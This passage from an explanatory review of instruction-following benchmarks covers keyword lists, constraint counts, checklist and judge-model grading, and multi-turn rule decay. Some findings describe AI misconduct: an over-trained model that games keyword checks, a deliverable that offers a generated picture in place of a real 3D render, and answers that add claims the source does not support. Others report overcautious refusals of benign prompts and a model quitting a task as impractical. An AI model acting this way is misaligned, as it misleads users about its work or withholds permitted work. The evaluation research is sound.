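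These averages don't fit the simple formula, since 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1%. The likely reason is that the formula is meant for one model at a time, and the averages mix strong models with weak ones. A single model that got 40% of its eight-constraint answers completely right would add nearly three percentage points to the average of 15 models.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but the rate at which it met every requirement still fell below 50% at seven constraints. For 12 of the models, the rate fell below 50% at three or fewer. The constraints were hard, though. One sample prompt was for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" and with no word longer than eight letters. Even with only one constraint, the models failed about three times in ten on average.

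### Five hundred keywords

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called IFScale to measure how well models follow a growing list of easy instructions. The model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 exact words from American companies' annual filings, and a program searches the report for each word. The researchers ran 20 models five times at every list length. They tried again when a model refused, produced little more than a list of words or wrote an incoherent report, so the results leave out some of the worst failures.

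The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included just under 69% of the words from a list of 500. The table gives the per-requirement rate for six of the models.

| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high effort) | 100.0% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
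| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100.0% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason at length before answering, stayed almost perfect until at least about 150 words and then dropped. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined fairly steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell sharply early on and then levelled off at a low rate.

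When asked to include 100 words, Gemini included 98.4% of them. If its misses were independent, only about 20% of its reports would have included every word, so "almost perfect" is a generous description for someone who needs them all.

Models also tended to miss more words near the end of the list. With a 100-word list, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was 3.4 times as high for the last third as for the first third. Across the models, this bias was slight for short lists, strongest at around 150 to 200 words, and weaker for the longest lists, where models missed words throughout. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect with up to 12 constraints, which fits this pattern. Putting the most important instructions first is therefore most useful for lists of medium length.

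The researchers separated omitted words from altered ones, such as "accountable" where the prompt required "accountability". Most of the errors were omissions, so the low scores were not mainly a product of strict checking, which penalizes altered words that most readers would forgive. With 500 words to include, GPT-4.1 omitted about five for every one it altered, and Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35.

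A judge model rated most models' reports as coherent even when the keyword lists were long. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini, which wrote short reports. With 500 keywords, o3's reports were so short that about one word in three would have had to be a keyword to include them all.

### The 2026 rerun

Models have improved greatly at this task. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated IFScale and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first reran three of the original models and got scores within 3 percentage points of the old ones for short lists and within about 10 for lists of 500, so the setup seems sound.

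The newer models included every word on lists of 500, so the testers had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find the models' limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving words out at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 got to about 5,000 before it missed half. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

Some failures were also new. Claude's safety filter rejected many of the prompts, because a long enough list of random words will contain some that look dangerous together. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that a coherent report with so many required words wasn't practical.

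No independent team seems to have repeated the extended test, and the samples were small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek. The improvement on keywords is still very probably real, because it is so large. Arize's broader claim, that models can now track about 2,000 instructions, is much weaker, because Arize concedes that including keywords is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

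GPT-5.5, which was tested in both studies, could include 99% of 5,000 keywords, but it failed more than half the time in Vasileva's test when given seven constraints. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because a report with 99% of the keywords is still missing 50 of them and would score zero if it had to meet every requirement. The rest comes from the kind of constraint. A keyword can go anywhere and needs no further attention once it is included, but a rule about sentence length or paragraph count applies until the last line. Vasileva found that with each added constraint, compliance fell twice as much for constraints on structure as for constraints on word choice.

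Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested lists that mix the two kinds. Every prompt asked for a short essay and had the same five rules, including a word-count range, an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of answers with ten rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and 0% with 80. The other four models did much the same, and none followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of answers.

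These figures are also a good test of *pⁿ*. If Sonnet 5 had remained as reliable on each rule as it was with ten, it would have got about 77% of answers right at 40 rules and 60% at 80. The added rules were mostly easy, so its results should have been even better. Eliav found the same collapse when counting only the five shared rules, so the models were breaking rules they could follow in a shorter list. The word-count range is a likely cause, because every compulsory word uses up some of the permitted length.

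The number of instructions alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a prompt demands. Kutomanov argues that all existing tests confound this number with difficulty, and proposes a standard unit. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replace one word with another, so the rules are equally simple and don't interact. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The limit fell to about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. Nobody has yet published such a figure for a current leading model, so the method is still only promising.

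### Which constraints fail most often

The kind of constraint also mattered in Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark*, which used human graders. Deccan AI is a data vendor, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic tests aren't enough. Experts wrote 278 prompts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and three people scored each answer. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Constraint | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
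|---|---|---|
| Mention a given word | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoid a given word | 14.6% | 25.0% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | 16.9% | 24.7% |
| Reach a word count, within 5% | 18.8% | 27.4% |
| Reach a sentence count | 40% | 28% |
| Follow a table format | 42.6% | 10.6% |

GPT-5.2 did better overall, but Gemini was clearly the safer choice for tables, a difference that a single average doesn't show. Neither model counted sentences reliably.

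GPT-5.2 and Gemini both failed to include a required word more than a tenth of the time, which is surprising because newer models can include thousands of them. The prompts may explain this, because the experts gave many of them requirements that were hard to satisfy together, and sometimes impossible. When they were impossible, graders gave full marks to an answer that pointed out the contradiction, which GPT-5.2 did more often. It fully succeeded on 70.5% of contradictory prompts, compared with 44.8% for Gemini, which tended to attempt both requirements and satisfy neither. A program that checks each constraint separately would have failed every answer to these prompts, including the most helpful ones, which pointed out the contradiction.

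The study needs independent checking. Newer models have since replaced the two it covers, and Deccan AI gives Gemini's success rate on prompts with competing requirements as 78.6% in one place and 67.3% in another.

### A perfect score for a bad answer

The main strength of scoring by program is that anyone can run the same check on the same answers and get the same number. It is also cheap. The 2026 rerun of IFScale cost $209, including trial runs.

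However, a program can only test requirements that someone has written a check for. A general-purpose checker could handle only one of the six requirements in the councillor's message, the length limit. The library answer kept to that limit, so it would score 100% even though it left two of the three questions unanswered. A search for the word "recommend" wouldn't catch the forbidden advice either, because the answer says "should consider".

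IFEval has the same gap. For the ice rink question, the program checks only whether the answer has fewer than 487 words. An answer that left out the year or named the wrong rink would pass.

Training against such checks can make this much worse. Pyatkin and colleagues show an over-trained model's response to a maths problem about the price of potted flowers. The prompt also asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices.

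Some of these constraints may be ones that nobody would want. One in IFBench requires a response to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem contrived, and that many of the limits real users set are hard to check. Odd constraints are useful in tests because a model is unlikely to have been trained on them. But a low score on them is weak evidence that a model will ignore an ordinary request for a short answer in plain English.

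The constraints in these tests also usually apply to the whole answer. *LIFT* (2026) describes a newer test that includes constraints on only part of a document and constraints on content as well as form. Ordinary instructions often include such constraints, such as a request for a two-sentence summary at the top of a long report, or for figures only in the budget section. A program has to find the right section before it can check these. Checking whether the summary covers the report's main finding would require understanding both the summary and the report.

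## Checking that every part was answered, and whether a model can be the judge

A program can count the words in the library answer, but it can't check whether the answer explains the summer drop in visits. That takes a reader who understands both the request and the answer. The reader usually works from a *checklist* (or rubric), a list of yes-or-no questions, one for each requirement. The reader can be a person or a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's answers. Judge models are faster and cheaper than people, so they often do the scoring, and trust in a checklist score then depends on how reliable the judge model is.

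### Building and scoring a checklist

The grader splits the request into requirements, such as the six in the councillor's message, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The library answer would pass "Does the answer discuss the summer drop?" but fail "Does the answer give a cause for the summer drop?", so only the second question shows that the answer was redirected. A ban should become a question such as "Is the answer free of recommendations?", so that "yes" always means the requirement was met.

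The reader then answers each question separately, with the source at hand where necessary, and the grader combines the marks. The simplest result is the per-requirement rate. A grader who thinks some requirements matter more can give each requirement *i* a weight *wᵢ* and a mark *sᵢ* of 1 or 0, and calculate

score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

If the councillor's three questions count double, the library answer earns 2 points for the number of visits and 1 each for the source and length limits. That makes 4 out of 9, or 44%, compared with 50% when all six requirements count equally.

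Separate marks also help a grader see what went wrong. *Compound-QA* (2024), a test of questions that contain several sub-questions, describes three typical errors in the open models of the time. The models skipped sub-questions, merged two related ones into one unclear reply, or went off topic and never reached a valid answer. Merging is the hardest to score. If a user asks why library visits fell and why book loans fell, and the model gives one explanation for both, the grader has to decide whether that explanation answers each question.

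### Checklists written by experts

Users leave out requirements that any professional would assume, as the biologists did with their toxicity protocol. An expert can add these to the checklist. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 samples across 11 professional tasks, including clinical notes and summaries of court cases. Experts wrote or validated a checklist of 5 to 41 items for each task. The checklist for court cases includes the cause of action, the law it rests on and the remedy sought, and took more than 10 hours of expert work.

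In the scoring method, called CLEAR, a model extracts what the answer being scored contains on each checklist item, or writes "N/A" if there is nothing. A model does the same for an expert's reference answer. Instead of giving a simple yes or no, the judge then compares the two extracts for each item in both directions. Suppose the expert wrote that the plaintiffs wanted damages and an injunction, and the answer being scored mentions only damages. The item counts towards *precision* (P) because everything in that answer's extract is also in the expert's, but it doesn't count towards *recall* (R) because the injunction is missing. The final score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R), which stays low unless both P and R are high. With P at 60% and R at 20%, F1 is 30%, below their ordinary average of 40%.

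The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 26.8 out of 100. On the hardest task, drafting a legal statement of facts from transcripts, every model scored below 8. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

The answers contained something relevant for more than 67% of the checklist items, so much of the shortfall came from content that was present but wrong or incomplete. On one task, summarising companies' environmental and social reports, answers that covered more items tended to score worse. A grader who checked only whether an answer mentioned each topic would have rated many of these answers highly, and so might a client who skimmed the headings.

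Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge after finding that its verdicts closely matched those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.89 on four tasks. This suggests the verdicts are consistent, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Human checks are stronger evidence. The team used them on the extraction step for two tasks and found it more than 90% faithful and complete.

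### When the source covers only part of the question

A fair checklist also has to allow for questions the model had no proper way to answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot on this, run in November. Each question had three parts, and the reference material given to the model often covered only one or two of them.

The five scenarios concerned UK immigration, international education and software tools. In one, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. Mohammadi ran each scenario with six versions of the material. Three versions covered one part of the question, two covered two parts, and one covered all three. This gave 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

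Some versions contained a trap. One version of the surcharge scenario stated that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but not what the payment buys. A model can easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family, which the material doesn't support.

A judge model gave each part one of six verdicts.

| Does the material cover the part? | What the answer does | Verdict |
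|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answers from the material alone | Correct answer |
| Yes | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim | Answer plus claim |
| Yes | Leaves the part unanswered | Unnecessary withholding |
| No | Makes no claim | Correct withholding |
| No | Makes a claim anyway | Unsupported claim |
| Yes or no | Declines on safety or policy grounds | Refusal |

A hedged claim still counts as a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on your visa" would count. A claim that happens to be true also counts, because the test measures whether the answer stays within the material.

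The pilot tested two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, with five answers to each case. The default prompt told the model only that it was an advisory assistant and that its reference material followed. For a second run, Mohammadi added an instruction to "Answer only from the reference material above" and to say so if the material didn't cover part of the question.

| | Haiku, default | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, default | Llama, with instruction |
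|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts refused | 1% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

The drop in unsupported claims is far too large to be noise, even in a pilot of this size. The 71% and 90% figures come from the default prompt, which never told the models to keep to the material. A model that filled a gap from general knowledge therefore broke no stated limit, and some users would have wanted it to fill the gap. The figures also vary a lot by subject. Haiku filled 40% of the gaps in the scenario on family members' rights and 97% in the one on automating job applications.

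The instruction had a small cost for Llama, which began to withhold some answers that the material did contain.

Most of the remaining failures were answers that overstated the source. The source said that many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered the question about job sites' terms with a flat "No". Another answer gave 6.5 as "the score needed" in English, when the source said that most programmes require it. A student with a 6.0 who read that might not look for a programme that would accept that score.

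### Why withholding can be the right answer

When a model may use only the reference material, "the material does not say whether healthcare is free" meets the requirement, as an honest note about a missing Sunday figure would in the library example. A grader who counted it as a partial answer would reward models for guessing.

Some standard measures have a similar flaw. RAGAS, a widely used open-source evaluation library, calculates a "faithfulness" score, the share of an answer's statements that the supplied material supports. RAGAS counts the sentence "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the material doesn't contain it. Mohammadi ran RAGAS on 20 hand-labelled answers, and all of them scored below the maximum, including five with no unsupported claims.

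The pilot's scoring is too lenient about silence. If the model says nothing about a part the material doesn't cover, the scoring counts that as correct withholding, even when the instruction told the model to point out the gap. The user then can't tell whether the model missed the question or lacked the material to answer it. The 0% therefore means that Haiku stopped making unsupported claims, but not necessarily that it told the user about every gap.

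### How much depends on the judge

Haiku was also the judge in the main results, so it marked its own answers. To test it, Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten answers (30 parts each) without looking at the judge's verdicts, and calculated kappa. The formula is

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the share of labels that match and *pₑ* is the share that would match by chance. In the first round, 28 of 30 labels matched. Chance would have produced about 39%, so kappa was 0.89. That round had no verdict for added claims. In the second round, which did, only 18 labels matched and kappa fell to 0.45. With clearer rules in the third round, it was 0.52.

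Of the twelve disagreements in the second round, five were Mohammadi's errors, three were added claims that the judge clearly missed, and four were borderline. People and models can both tell whether an answer addresses a question, but both have trouble deciding whether it goes slightly beyond the source. The samples were small and came from different runs, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

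Mohammadi then rescored all the answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the default prompt, it found added claims in 56% of the covered parts in Haiku's answers, up from 25% with the Haiku judge, and in 41% of those in Llama's, up from 26%. As a result, Haiku no longer had a clear lead over Llama. The Haiku judge had marked 54% of Haiku's parts and 44% of Llama's as handled correctly, while the Sonnet judge marked 30% and 32%.

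The larger finding held after the change of judge. By the Sonnet judge's ratings, the instruction cut unsupported claims from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama. An effect of that size is fairly trustworthy whichever judge measured it, but a ten-point lead that rests on one judge calls for caution. Both judges are Claude models, and a judge from another company might have disagreed with them in other ways.

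Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to compare pairs of GDPval deliverables in place of professional experts, and measured how closely its verdicts matched theirs. A verdict is 1 if the model's deliverable is judged better, 0 if the human's is, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts, so if an expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5.

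The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. The grader covered about three-quarters of the distance from that floor to the experts' level. It did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output, and the team marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ones the grader couldn't grade. Its verdicts are overall preferences, so they don't show how often it detected that something was missing from a deliverable.

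Results from education are similar. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) gave experienced teachers three comments on the same lesson or essay and asked which differed most in content. Judge models matched the teachers' choices better than any other automatic method, but not as well as the teachers matched each other. *IDEAlign* recommends using judge models to sort work before people review it.

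### Judging whole freelance projects

Judge models can be much less accurate when the answer is a folder of files. The best evidence for this comes from the Remote Labor Index, which also includes one of the few figures for how often AI systems deliver incomplete work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the work a professional produced from them. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

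The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), because both would reject nearly all of them.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but dropped the checklists because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design work. The automation rate therefore measures much more than task fidelity. The evaluators also wrote their reasons, and the team sorted about 400 of these evaluations by type of fault.

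| Fault | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

A deliverable could have several faults, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed, which a client could have noticed without judging the quality of the work. The incomplete ones lacked components or source files, or contained videos that stopped early, such as one that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Because the figure includes malformed work, the share with something missing may be a little lower.

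The best system in the original test, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行*, a Chinese news report from July 2026, gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects it had finished before US export controls interrupted the run. Even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

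The newer systems also had better tools, up to 24 hours for each project and, in Fable 5's case, a budget of $150, so the models themselves account for only part of the rise. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher. The update has no new count of incomplete deliverables, so these results don't show whether that problem has shrunk as fast as the automation rate has grown.

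Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to act as a judge. It inspected both deliverables in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the work. The team set the agent's acceptance threshold so that its overall pass rate on four older systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried it on two new models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
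|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The team chose the threshold to produce the match on the older systems, so the match isn't evidence that the judge was accurate. It could have passed the right number of projects but the wrong ones. More of the newer models' work passed, presumably because it looked better at a glance than the cruder work the threshold was set for.

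The judge did put the models in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. That makes it useful for telling whether a new model is better than an old one, but less so for measuring the difference. Opus 4.8 succeeded a third more often than GPT-5.5 according to people, but only about 5% more often according to the judge.

In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it should have been rendered from was a crude, untextured block. A judge that looked only at the picture would have marked the requirement for realistic images as met. To find the problem, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the shapes, and current agents are still poor at operating such software.

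### Why missing content is hard to notice

Even in plain text, where a judge needs no special software, language models are much better at spotting an addition than an omission. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a model a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking it to list the missing lines. A short program could solve this task. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes.

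Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6. On the code changes, no model scored above 40. On poems with lines inserted instead of deleted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored close to 99.5. With deletions, they scored 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 respectively.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in *attention*, the mechanism by which language models draw on their input. For each word it produces, the model forms a query, compares it with a key for every piece of text it has received, and draws most heavily on the pieces that match best. The model can match an inserted line because that line has its own keys, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy. To find a deletion, the model has to look for each line of the original in the copy and detect that one is missing.

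To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something.

| Model | Average F1, gaps unmarked | Average F1, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also tells the model where to look, which would make the task easier for people too. Whatever the cause, the results are a reason for caution about using models as judges, since a judge has to notice when an answer doesn't cover a checklist item.

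These models are from 2025, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance in a task closer to grading. Three Qwen2.5 models were asked to correct draft answer keys. They removed 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had planted, but the two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the valid entries that researchers had deleted. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of more than five unsupported additions to each key that was already complete.

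In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes that AI systems write from medical consultations. They took accurate notes and either removed one fact, such as a drug allergy, or added or altered something. A judge then scored the damaged and intact notes against the transcript. Across eight judge designs, the damaged note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

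In practice, a judge has only one note and no intact copy to compare it with. Telling the judge to also check for completeness made it flag about 40% of the notes with an omission, but it flagged 32% of the perfect notes too, so the instruction mostly made it flag more notes whether or not anything was missing.

The lead author works at Composo, which runs its own judge in production and so has a commercial interest in the subject. That judge did no better than the others, at 52% on omissions and 89% on additions and alterations. The researchers did not let the eight judges reason before answering, to reflect normal costs. Judges that are allowed to reason first might do better.

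People don't seem to have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians did poorly overall, catching only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, but they caught about the same share of the other errors.

### Listing first, then checking

The best remedy Fox and colleagues found is to give the judge specific facts to look for, rather than asking it whether anything is missing. A model first lists the important facts in the transcript without access to the note, and a judge then checks whether each one is in the note. A checklist works better than a single overall question for the same reason: each item gives the judge something definite to look for.

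With this method, the system flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the perfect ones. A single long prompt that covered both steps and let the model reason at length flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. The best of the eight ordinary judges flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. The improvement is large, but even the single prompt missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission.

The quality of the list matters a great deal, because a list that is too short misses omissions and one full of trivial items makes nearly every answer look incomplete. A judge with a checklist of about 25 items, written by a model from the transcript, ranked the damaged note below the intact one 65% of the time, barely better than the best judge without a checklist. A cruder method that listed about 62 facts reached 82% using its coverage score. But hardly any real note contains all 62 facts, so the method's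 normal rule flagged 98.7% of the perfect notes.

Both of the better methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a doctor's examination findings might omit a symptom that the diagnosis still mentions. It is debatable whether this counts as an omission, since a careful reader could still find the information.

Naming the item to check doesn't always help a model judge when the answer contains pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from images and asked models directly whether that part was visible. Nine recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, correctly answered "no" in only 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, while people were right 97.6% of the time. The models may have answered from what such objects normally look like. A judge could make the same mistake with a chart that lacks a requested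 label.

Answers to ordinary requests should be easier to check than medical consultations, because the user has already written down most of what belongs on the checklist. "Does the answer give the cost of Sunday opening?" is a specific question about a short text, and a current judge model would very probably answer it correctly.

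## Simulated conversations: instructions given early and lost later

Most of the tests described so far put the whole request into one message, but real conversations are often longer. The councillor might open with "Don't recommend anything", ask about visits, staffing and e-books, and then find a recommendation in the sixth answer. To study such cases, researchers script a conversation or have a second language model play the user. The simulated user either spreads one task over several messages or states a rule once and moves on to other things, and researchers record when the model stops complying.

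The model may have made the stray recommendation because it stopped applying the ban although nothing had changed, or because the councillor had just asked "What should I tell the committee?" and it took the question as lifting the ban. A similar failure can start with a wrong guess. Suppose the councillor asks for the 2025 visitor total, gets the figure for the calendar year, and only then mentions that the library's year starts in April. If the model keeps using its first figure, it is relying on an assumption the user has corrected. These failures all look like ignored instructions in a transcript, so researchers need different tests to tell them apart.

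| What went wrong | A test that can isolate it |
|---|---|
| The model stopped applying a rule | State the rule once, then make only unrelated requests |
| The model took a later request as replacing the rule | Compare later requests that conflict with the rule and ones that don't |
| The model held on to an early wrong guess | Delete its earlier replies and have it answer again |

### One request in several messages

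Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut each of 600 complete instructions into pieces they called shards. In one school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting follow in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing the shard that fitted best at each point and rewording it. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the shards ran out.

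The 15 models also received each instruction in its original form and as a bulleted list of all the shards. The list controlled for rewording by putting the same reworded pieces in a single message. Scores with the list averaged 95.1% of the original scores, but scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces arrived one at a time, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time from the original instructions, 86.5% from the lists and 46.0% in conversation. Scores fell in the conversations even though the models had the advantage of being able to try again after each message.

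Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so they conclude that the models mostly became less consistent.

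That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six kinds of task were pass-or-fail, and on those a model needs only two successes in ten runs to have an aptitude of 100, so a drop from ten successes to two would count entirely as unreliability. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but a user who has only one conversation may not get that run.

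### Smaller losses in newer models

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same six kinds of task. When the task was given in several messages instead of one, scores out of 100 fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o.

The effect has shrunk. In the new experiment, Luna's loss was a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's, which was 19.3 points. Comparing Luna with GPT-4o's average loss of about 28 points in the original 2025 experiment, which used somewhat different settings, would overstate the improvement by making Luna's loss look half as large. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss both with and without a system that fetches documents for the model.

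### A wrong guess that nobody corrects

According to Laban and Hayashi, models attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier attempts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute more of the problem to the conversation itself. They argue that an early guess is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and the simulated user never says that the guess was wrong but just supplies the next fact, which the model can easily take as approval. A real person who saw a wrong assumption would often object.

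Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models and better training can't close the gap on their own, because users leave out information that the model needs. That explanation is weak for this test, because the user has revealed everything by the last message. It also fits poorly with *Found in Conversation*, in which Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

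Li and colleagues tested the early-guess explanation more directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. If the model's own earlier replies were the main problem, most of the loss should have disappeared. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss across the five models.

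The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 on coding, probably because the deleted drafts contained useful work. On pass-or-fail tasks, the deletion turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, since models can give different answers when rerun. Early guesses probably explain many of the failures with software tools, but they can't explain all of them.

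### A rule stated once

A better test of whether rules fade is to state a rule at the start and then change the subject. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed those that models follow anyway or on which judge models disagreed. A simulated person then asked 50 everyday questions while the rule stayed in force.

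The average accuracy of the 11 models fell by 26% between the first answer and the last when they had one rule to follow, by 38% when they had three rules from the start, and by 63% when the user added the rules one after another. Most were open models, some of them small. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by at most 12% with one rule, but by 40% when the rules accumulated.

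When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level, even late in the conversation. The length of the conversation alone therefore doesn't stop a model from following rules. What matters is how long ago the user stated them. The questions didn't conflict with the rules and there was no early guess to defend, so this is the clearest evidence that models simply stop applying rules. (A reply that breaks a rule may also serve as an example for the next reply, which is a separate cause.)

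*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding simulated user, who adds, changes and withdraws constraints, switches topics, returns to earlier ones, and leaves after three failed answers in a row. Its test, EvolIF, has 150 conversations.

| Model | Average turns before the user left | Turns that met every constraint | Longest run of such turns |
|---|---|---|---|
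| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

The first column slightly overstates the models' performance because it includes the three failures that made the user leave. The failures also came in clusters. GPT-5 failed on 27% of its turns. If those failures had been randomly distributed, three in a row would have taken about 68 turns on average, but the user left after 19. This is probably because models tend not to recover a constraint once they lose it, while new constraints accumulate.

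Jia and colleagues also report that no model recovered from failures more than 30% of the time, but their stopping rule lowers this figure because every conversation it cuts off ends in failures with no recovery. A model that failed once, recovered on the next turn and didn't fail again until the last three turns would score only 33%.

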